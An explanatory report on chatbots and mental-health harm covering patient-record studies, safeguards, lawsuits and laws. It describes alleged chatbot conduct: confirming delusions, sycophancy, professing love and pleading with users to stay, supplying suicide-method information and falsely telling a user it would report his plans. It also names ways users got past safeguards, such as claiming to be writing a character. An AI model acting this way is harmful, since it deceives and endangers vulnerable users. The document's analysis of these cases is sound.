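Applying the 0.15% rate to other chatbots adds further uncertainty. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that 243 million Americans use chatbots weekly, which at that rate would mean about 365,000 people a week. But they warn that any difference between ChatGPT and its rivals matters more now, because OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% during 2024 and 2025. Companion apps are the biggest worry. Character.AI alone had 45 million monthly users in 2025, many of them teenagers, and nobody knows whether they are in crisis more or less often than ChatGPT's users.

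### Patient records in Denmark and Tennessee

Unlike a company's data, hospital records can link chatbot use to a diagnosed illness. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a study of records from the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", and for twenty common misspellings that ChatGPT had supplied. Two of the researchers then read the notes the search found.

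In October 2026, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues published a larger study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. They searched the records of people who had received mental health care at a medical centre in Tennessee. They counted only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, whereas the Danish team looked for any kind of harm.

| | Central Denmark | Tennessee |
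|---|---|---|
| Period covered | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Patients whose records were searched | Nearly 54,000 | 215,712 |
| Patients left after the search for AI terms | 126 | 73 |
| Patients whom chatbot use may have harmed | 38 | 28 |
| Of these, patients with worsened delusions or psychosis | 11 | 28 |
| Worsened delusions or psychosis, as a share of all patients | 0.020% | 0.013% |

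The Danish study found a far higher overall rate of harm, with 38 cases among a quarter as many patients, but the rates are much closer for delusions and psychosis alone. According to Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, the other Danish cases included six patients with worsened suicidal thoughts or questions about self-harm, and five with eating disorders who used chatbots to count calories obsessively.

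Neither rate is a good estimate of how often chatbots harm psychiatric patients. Doctors in the Danish service do not routinely ask about chatbots, so the researchers found only cases where the subject came up and somebody wrote it down. Østergaard calls the results "the tip of the iceberg". The Tennessee rate also looks low because its denominator of 215,712 patients includes people being treated for any mental health problem, while only those with a psychotic disorder could count as cases.

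Other features of the study could exaggerate the harm. A doctor is more likely to write about a chatbot that seems to be making a patient worse than about one that helps with shopping lists. Østergaard had suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions, and he led the team that decided which notes to count. The researchers acknowledge that the patients might have got worse without a chatbot.

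According to Bergson and colleagues, the chatbot appeared to amplify existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases and became the subject of the delusion in six. Only three patients seemed to have been healthy until the chatbot set off new symptoms. If these judgements are right, chatbots worsen existing problems much more often than they create new ones, which fits what is known about Pierre.

Seventeen of the 28 patients were having their first episode of psychosis, compared with three of the 17 whose records mentioned harmless chatbot use. The researchers suggest that people are especially vulnerable early in the illness. The difference could also arise because doctors ask more questions when they first meet a patient, or because people start confiding in a chatbot when their thoughts are becoming strange. The researchers also note that 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in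 May 2024. That fits the model's reputation for flattery, but by then many more people were using chatbots and doctors had heard more about the problem.

The Tennessee paper says that its 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07% of weekly users showing possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two figures aren't comparable, because the first covers more than three years and counts patients whom a chatbot seemed to harm, while the second covers a week and counts users with such signs, whatever caused them.

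Reports from people who come forward are more detailed, but they cannot be used to estimate how often harm occurs. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 accounts through a survey about harm. Eleven mentioned suicidal thoughts and four mentioned a death by suicide. Of the 102 accounts that described delusions, 50 described the chatbot confirming them. In the other 52, the person reporting may not have known what the chatbot wrote, or the delusion may have grown without the chatbot's agreement.

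### People who say a chatbot helped

In the Danish records, 32 patients used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness, compared with 38 with possible harm. Another 20 used them for practical tasks. These counts don't show how often chatbots help relative to how often they harm, because doctors have less reason to record constructive use.

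In the study of Replika users mentioned earlier, 3% of the participants, all students aged 18 or over, said the app had stopped them from attempting suicide. Zuromski and colleagues also cite interviews in which suicidal users valued the emotional connection they felt with a chatbot. Some people in crisis seem to choose a chatbot because they fear stigma or being sent to hospital, and they may otherwise tell no one.

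Statements like these have the same weakness as Claire's, because they are about something that did not happen. Three percent of Replika's roughly 2.5 million active users would be 75,000 people. At the worldwide rate, about 225 of those 2.5 million would die by suicide in a year. Replika users may be at much higher risk than average, and attempts are far more common than deaths. Still, some of the students probably would not have made an attempt even without the app. The students may sincerely believe that the app saved them, and some may be right.

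Comfort from a chatbot can also do harm if it replaces treatment. Zuromski and colleagues worry that a young person who feels understood by a chatbot will put off talking to a parent or doctor while symptoms get worse. They work for Crisis Text Line, which connects people in crisis with human counsellors, so they have an interest in whether people turn to chatbots instead. Their concern is sensible, but there is as little evidence for it as there is that chatbots save lives.

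*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed people with recent suicidal thoughts, self-harm, emergency care or a diagnosed condition who had used a chatbot for support in the past year. They were asked what had helped and what had harmed them. Choosing participants by their condition is fairer than advertising for stories of harm, but such a survey leaves out people who died and people who never used a chatbot.

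### Studies that could answer the question

As of August 2026, Zuromski and colleagues knew of no study that had followed young chatbot users over time to see whether their suicide risk changed. The Tennessee study is described as a cohort study, but it did not compare the health of chatbot users with that of similar non-users. No published case-control study seems to have examined whether chatbot use is linked to suicide risk in adults either.

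A case-control study would match people who had attempted or died by suicide with people of the same age, sex and psychiatric history who had not. Researchers would then compare the two groups' chatbot conversations over the preceding weeks, with permission from the users or their families. This would be quicker than waiting for rare events and would include conversations that no doctor had asked about. But matching on past illness does not account for a decline in mental health in the last month, which might lead a person both to use a chatbot and to attempt suicide.

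Zuromski and colleagues suggest following patients closely instead. Teenagers who had been in hospital for suicidal thoughts, for example, would answer short questions several times a day about their mood and whom they had turned to, and would share their chatbot conversations. Researchers could then see whether the patients began to feel worse before or after certain replies. The order of events could still mislead, because chatbots also reply differently to desperate messages.

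A randomised trial would deal with both problems. It would be wrong to assign anyone a chatbot that researchers expect to be harmful, but a company with a safety update ready could give it to a random half of its users first and to the rest later. With the users' consent, researchers could compare hospital visits and deaths in the two groups. Because chance alone decided who got the safer replies, a difference would show that the replies affect these outcomes.

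If it counted only deaths, such a trial would need to follow about 33 million people for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction from 9 deaths per 100,000. If it instead counted suicide attempts among people at high risk, 5% of whom would normally attempt suicide within a year, it would need only 8,000 to 9,000 participants to detect a fall of a quarter.

Companies with hundreds of millions of users could reach either number, and they are familiar with the method. Chai was already assigning groups of 10,000 new users to different versions of its chatbot by early 2023, when Pierre was talking to Eliza, but its published results covered how long people talked and whether they came back.

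## Safeguards, lawsuits and laws on emotional harm

Companies have added many safeguards since 2023, often soon after a death, a lawsuit or a regulator's order. No company appears to have published a trial showing that a safeguard reduces suicide attempts or psychosis. Existing tests mostly measure whether a safeguard switches on and whether users can get around it.

### Crisis detection and long conversations

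Many apps run a classifier, a program that reads a message and estimates the probability that the writer is in danger. If the estimate passes a threshold, the app shows a helpline, switches to a more cautious model or instructs the chatbot to reply differently. A low threshold catches more people at risk but also interrupts people who aren't, such as a student writing about Hamlet. A classifier that reads one message at a time can miss a plan that emerges over several messages.

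Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI. The company answered that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also says he got past warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as that he was building a character. The parents' *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's systems tracked his decline and never stopped it. If the referrals and the tracking both happened, the systems mostly detected the risk but failed afterwards by letting the conversation continue.

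OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Two months later it estimated that a new version of GPT-5 stayed more than 95% reliable in them. If that means 95% of replies are acceptable, and errors are independent, a user has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of getting at least one bad reply in 50. GPT-5.4, a later model, still did worse after long conversations in the DelusionEval test. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests used different material. OpenAI wrote its own scenarios, while DelusionEval used real conversations, which are closer to the situation that the lawsuits describe.

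Showing a helpline also does little if nobody rings it, and the people in crisis whom Zuromski and colleagues interviewed had not.

### Handing over to a person

A trained person can ask a follow-up question, call a relative or send help, but the number of cases makes this difficult. OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in ChatGPT. If each needed 20 minutes with a counsellor, the conversations would take 400,000 hours a week. That would require more than 13,000 counsellors, each spending 30 hours a week in conversation. A company therefore has to decide which cases a person handles.

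Users may not know where that line is. Tech Justice Law's *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025), from an American organisation that sues technology companies, describes seven suits against OpenAI that month. In one, a family alleges that ChatGPT told a 26-year-old man it would report imminent and specific plans to the authorities. According to the suit, he later described such plans and no one was alerted. If so, the chatbot made a false statement about its own safeguard to someone who was relying on it.

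OpenAI faced a similar decision over violence. It banned the account of the person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. About a dozen employees had reportedly discussed whether to tell the authorities, and managers decided that the messages did not show a credible, imminent plan. The company has since changed its guidelines. A lower threshold for reporting would also have drawbacks, since some people confide in chatbots because they fear that a person would send them to hospital.

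### Break reminders

A break reminder appears after a set time and either suggests that the user stop or repeats that the chatbot is not human. Character.AI introduced one that appears after 60 minutes of continuous use. New York requires a reminder at least every three hours, but few people will see it, since even Chai's users averaged little more than an hour a day in 2024.

There is little direct evidence on whether the reminders work. Most users already know that the chatbot is not human, so reminding them of it tells them nothing new, and teenagers in the Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied grieved for companions they knew were artificial. A suggestion to take a break may be more useful. But an app undermines that suggestion if its character pleads with users to stay when they say goodbye, as many companion apps did in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues.

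### Parental controls and age limits

OpenAI launched parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. A parent who links an account to a teenager's can adjust the teenager's settings and may receive an alert if the system detects acute distress. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, bypassed the controls within minutes by logging out and opening a new account.

The controls also depend on parents seeing a reason to use them. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer whose 15-year-old son Mathias died by suicide in April 2026, is suing OpenAI. Mathias had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. "We were not worried," his father said of his use of it, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

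Children can get around a date-of-birth check by lying. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages from account details and behaviour, and it applies teenage settings to anyone who seems to be under 18. If 100,000 of a million users were minors, and such a system caught 90% of them but also flagged 5% of adults, it would restrict 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults and miss 10,000 minors. A third of the people it restricted would be adults, who would then have to prove their age or accept the teenage settings.

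Character.AI went further than estimating age. In late 2024 it gave under-18s a separate model with stricter filters, and some users complained that the characters had lost their personality. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar minors from open-ended conversations with characters. It first limited them to two hours a day, then closed the feature to them on 25 November. A ban removes the risk for every minor it reaches, but it also removes any help they were getting, and a determined teenager can find another app. These measures were only for minors, so they would not have protected Pierre, who was in his thirties.

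### Training against professed feelings

Developers can also train a chatbot not to claim feelings. Raters or a second model give low scores to replies such as "I need you", and training then makes such replies less common. Because this changes the chatbot's replies directly, it needs no detector and works for users who never mention a crisis.

Safeguards seem to work at least partly. In OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation, clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable answers about emotional reliance from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. In DelusionEval, GPT-5.4 also claimed sentience far less often than GPT-4o. Neither test followed users, so it is unknown whether they became less attached.

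The method suits general assistants better than companion apps, where many users want an affectionate character. A developer might let a character say that it enjoyed the conversation but not that it will suffer when the user leaves. Users can also write persona prompts, such as one for a jealous boyfriend, that ask for the lines the training discourages.

### The Setzer case

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide that February. She alleged that he had formed an intense attachment to one of its characters and become isolated, and that the company had marketed an untested product without adequate safeguards. According to the suit, the character urged him to "come home" in their last conversation, after he had expressed suicidal thoughts. Garcia also sued the company's two founders and Google,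 which had hired them in 2024.

Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment, which protects speech under the US Constitution, covers what its characters write. On 20 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. But she accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, so the argument could have returned later.

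On the other main issue, she treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. A failure to check ages is a design defect in this sense. A character's affectionate sentence is harder to classify, because it is both an expression and the result of how the company trained the model, and the ruling did not settle where the boundary lies.

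Some accounts make the decision sound more final than it was. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) states that the judge rejected the argument that chatbot output is protected, but she had only declined to accept it at that stage. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, as a defense for chatbots. Character.AI did not base its request for dismissal on that law. Tech Justice Law, which helped bring the case, stresses that the judge kept Google and the two founders in it. That may matter more to investors than the argument about speech.

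In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on undisclosed terms. The courts dismissed the settled cases in October, so no jury heard the evidence. Moen (2026) surveys court records in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, published on an app maker's website, and counts the May 2025 decision as the only substantive ruling. As of 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. Other judges may follow Conway's reasoning but don't have to.

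### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, points to both the lawsuits and the company's trouble earning money. In its filing, the company blames high costs, possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators. Both accounts suggest that the lawsuits were not the only cause.

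A bankruptcy of this type normally pauses private lawsuits against a company, and people with claims have to seek payment alongside its other creditors, but state enforcement can usually continue. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that it endangered children, and Pennsylvania sued in May over characters that presented themselves as licensed doctors.

Regulators worried because the conversations are also an asset, and users had told the characters things they told nobody else. Dozens of state attorneys general intervened to protect the data. In early December, Character.AI announced that a bidder had won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The company says the service will continue and user data will move with it, except that of users under 18.

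### Raine and the coordinated suits against OpenAI

The Raines filed their suit in San Francisco in August 2025. Besides the claims about monitoring, they allege that ChatGPT presented itself as the one that understood Adam, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and gave him information about suicide methods. They also say that OpenAI weakened its safeguards and shortened safety testing before releasing GPT-4o, the model he used.

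OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that he found information elsewhere, and that he broke its terms of use. It also says he told ChatGPT that he had reached out to people around him and they had ignored him. The claim about his earlier suicidal thoughts concerns causation and could matter a great deal at trial. The argument about terms of use is weaker, since a company that expects people in crisis to use its product can hardly rely on them to follow those terms.

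Similar suits followed quickly. California courts coordinated twelve cases in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman. Under an order such as the one in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), one judge handles the questions the cases share, while each family keeps its own claim. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes this as the start of large-scale product litigation. That fairly describes the size of the proceedings, but coordination does not mean a judge thinks the claims are sound.

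The families' main theory is strict product liability, which requires them to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that OpenAI was careless, as they would have to in an ordinary negligence case. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the parents in Raine argue ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a service, so strict liability doesn't apply. The families answer that choices such as putting emotional intimacy before safety are design decisions like any other. Focal News still described this as a central open question on 1 December.

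Even if the families win that argument, they must still prove that the defect caused the harm. The Habib case may be among the more difficult for OpenAI. A Tech Justice Law press release (2026) says that Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause for his death. The suit alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, raised dark existential ideas unprompted and romanticised the deaths of ancient philosophers. These are one side's claims, and a police inquiry can easily miss a teenager's distress.

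According to the press release, the coordinated litigation concerns GPT-4o, but OpenAI had withdrawn that model by late March 2026, when Mathias is said to have expressed suicidal thoughts. If the complaint's dates are right, at least the last conversations involved a newer model, and OpenAI could not simply respond that it had already replaced the model at fault.

Some plaintiffs are users suing over harm to themselves. Tech Justice Law also represents Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say that ChatGPT drove them into psychosis from which they are recovering. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says the chatbot deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Unlike Pierre and Adam Raine, surviving users can testify about what they believed before and after a given reply.

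### Other courts, and the suits against Google

In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a lawsuit over a man who killed his mother and then himself after conversations with ChatGPT. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the decision was procedural, because the state cases would not resolve all the claims. The decision did not settle any questions about products or speech.

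The speech question may return in a case about violence. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI wants the case dismissed, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October 2026 the widow told the court that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

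Courts can also act before anyone decides who is liable. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account blocked for several weeks, after his former girlfriend said that ChatGPT had fuelled his delusions about her and that she was in danger (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026).

Google faces at least three suits over its chatbot, Gemini. In *Gavalas v. Google*, a father alleges that Gemini convinced his 36-year-old son that he was on a secret mission to free an AI wife, and that this led to the son's suicide in October 2025. Google has said Gemini told the son it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line many times. OpenAI responded similarly in *Raine*. AI Law Wiki lists a first case management conference for June 2026. It also lists a second suit, *Huballa v. Google*, which has several plaintiffs and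 moved to federal court in April.

Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports the newest of the three cases, in which a North Carolina couple blame Gemini, which their 13-year-old daughter used on a school-issued laptop, for her "life-threatening obsession". They allege that the chatbot coached her in planning suicide. The case reached a federal court in California in November 2026. Parents have less control over a school-issued laptop, so the usual argument that families should supervise their children is weaker here.

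### The states' approach

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had done so in June. In *Texas's lawsuit raises credible concerns about OpenAI's misleading safety claims*, Hetzscholdt (2026) reports that Texas followed on 23 October and argues that several of the state's allegations lack robust evidence.

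The eight October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving consumers by promoting ChatGPT as safe when it knew of serious risks. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares them with the states' earlier case against Meta over social media. The complaints cite the chatbot's sycophancy and imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent and of advertising the app as suitable from the age of 12 or 13.

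A state that sues over misleading claims does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death, which is the hardest part of the families' cases. It has to show what OpenAI told the public, what the company knew and why the difference mattered to consumers. That depends mostly on internal documents, which companies have to hand over in litigation. The courts have not yet decided any of these cases.

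### The European ban, tested on Eliza

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Pierre died before the ban existed, so it cannot apply to his case, but the case is still useful for testing the ban's conditions.

| Condition in the ban | Support in the Eliza case | What is missing |
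|---|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Professed love and jealousy; Chai selected replies to prolong conversations | Whether Pierre's version used that selection, and who wrote its settings |
| The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | Pierre took a Bible verse as a sign from Eliza | How far his judgement was already impaired |
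| The person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken | His widow and a psychiatrist believed this | Proof of what he would have done without Eliza |
| The result is significant harm, or such harm is reasonably likely | He died | Nothing, if the other conditions hold |

A company's best defence is the word "purposefully". Chai could say that it wanted engaging replies and never chose manipulative ones. Under the Act's preamble, a company need not intend the harm, which weakens part of this defence. It is less clear whether selecting replies by their effect on users makes a technique purposeful, which is the same problem as deciding whether software can manipulate anyone.

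The phrase "reasonably likely" means a regulator would not have to prove what caused Pierre's death. It could instead ask Chai for its conversation logs and use them to show that certain replies tended to impair users' judgement in ways likely to cause harm. Such evidence is not public, but Chai might have it.

A second ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It has no condition about informed decisions, but it still requires material distortion and significant harm. If Pierre had a mental illness that counted as a disability, this ban might fit his case better than the general one. However, no diagnosis is public, and the list does not include loneliness or fear of climate change.

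### Harm that builds up slowly

Critics of the ban can argue that it works better against a single trick than against manipulation over a long relationship. For example, a companion app might tell a woman every evening that her friends don't deserve her. She might cancel one dinner, then another, and have no friends left after a year, even though no single reply significantly harmed her and she might have made any one of those decisions anyway.

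The Act's preamble does mention harms that accumulate over time, in the passage about exploiting vulnerable people. But a preamble only guides how a law is interpreted, and the general ban still applies only if the person made a decision they would not otherwise have made. A regulator could treat the woman's withdrawal from her friends as that decision, but it would need months of conversations and some idea of how her friendships would have gone without the app. The criticism is therefore right that such cases are hard to prove, even if the Act leaves room for them. No fine against a companion app under this ban appears to have become public.

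Rules about particular practices would be easier to enforce. For example, a law could forbid an app from pleading with a user who says goodbye, and an inspector could quickly test whether the app complied. But the law would not cover new tactics that developers devised or that emerged from training.

### California, New York and other rules

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, mostly regulates companies' conduct rather than outcomes for users. It applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators may offer one only if they have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. They must tell people they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise.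 When they know a user is a minor, they must also take measures against sexual content and remind the user every three hours to take a break.

Eliza would have failed the most important of these requirements. In the last published exchange, Pierre spoke of suicide and Eliza did not refer him to a crisis service. The disclosure rule would have made little difference, since he had told his wife that Eliza was a chatbot. The break reminders would not have applied to him because he was an adult. Chai's later helpline notice might have met the duty to refer users, but would not by itself have met the duty to prevent harmful content.

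The law also lets people sue for at least $1,000 per violation if they were injured as a result, so a family in Claire's position would again have to show causation. From July 2027 operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That number could mislead, because more than 100 referrals for one boy would look like diligence.

New York's law took effect two months before California's. It requires companion apps to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help, and its reminders every three hours apply to adults as well. The state's attorney general enforces it, and the fines pay for suicide prevention. Because the state does not have to prove an injury, New York's law would probably have been the easiest to enforce against an app like Chai's.

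Federal action has been more limited. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission asked seven companies how they test companion chatbots and protect minors. The GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks, passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously in April 2026 and went to the full Senate. Since August 2026, another part of the EU's AI Act has required chatbots to be recognisable as AI. Pierre already knew Eliza was an AI, so neither this requirement nor California's disclosure rule would have told him anything new.

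### Italy and Replika

Italy used privacy law to act against a companion app before any of these laws existed. Its data protection authority issued an order against Replika in February 2023 because the app did not check ages and did not block users even when they said they were minors. In 2025 the authority fined Luka, the company that makes Replika, €5 million because it had lacked a valid legal basis for using people's data, had not properly explained what it did with the data and had not kept minors out. The authority also found that the age checks were still inadequate and opened a second inquiry into how Luka trained its model.

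Privacy law has a practical advantage because a regulator can act on missing age checks or a vague privacy policy without showing that anyone was harmed. The Belgian complaint against Chai relied on privacy law for similar reasons. But privacy law addresses emotional harm only indirectly. A company could obtain valid consent, describe its data use accurately and still run a companion chatbot that makes users feel guilty for leaving.

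### The cost of blocking too much

The Italian order also led to the change that many Replika users grieved over, which the regulator probably did not expect. Luka chose to apply that change worldwide. A narrower one might have satisfied the regulator, but companies under legal threat tend to cut whatever is easiest.

A chatbot that blocks too much may do serious damage in a crisis. Suppose a man writes that he has been thinking about death since his brother's funeral. If the company behind the app fears a lawsuit, the app might end the conversation and display a phone number. He may not be suicidal, and he has just learned that the subject is unwelcome. Next time he may leave out the important part, or move to an app with no safeguards.

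This worry is a good reason not to end every conversation in which someone mentions death. It does little to justify what the families allege, because a chatbot can keep talking with a suicidal person while refusing to discuss methods or help with a farewell message, and can encourage them to tell someone. Age limits are harder to reconcile with the worry because they prevent minors from having the conversation at all. Researchers have not yet measured what happened to the teenagers who lost their Character.AI companions in November 2025.
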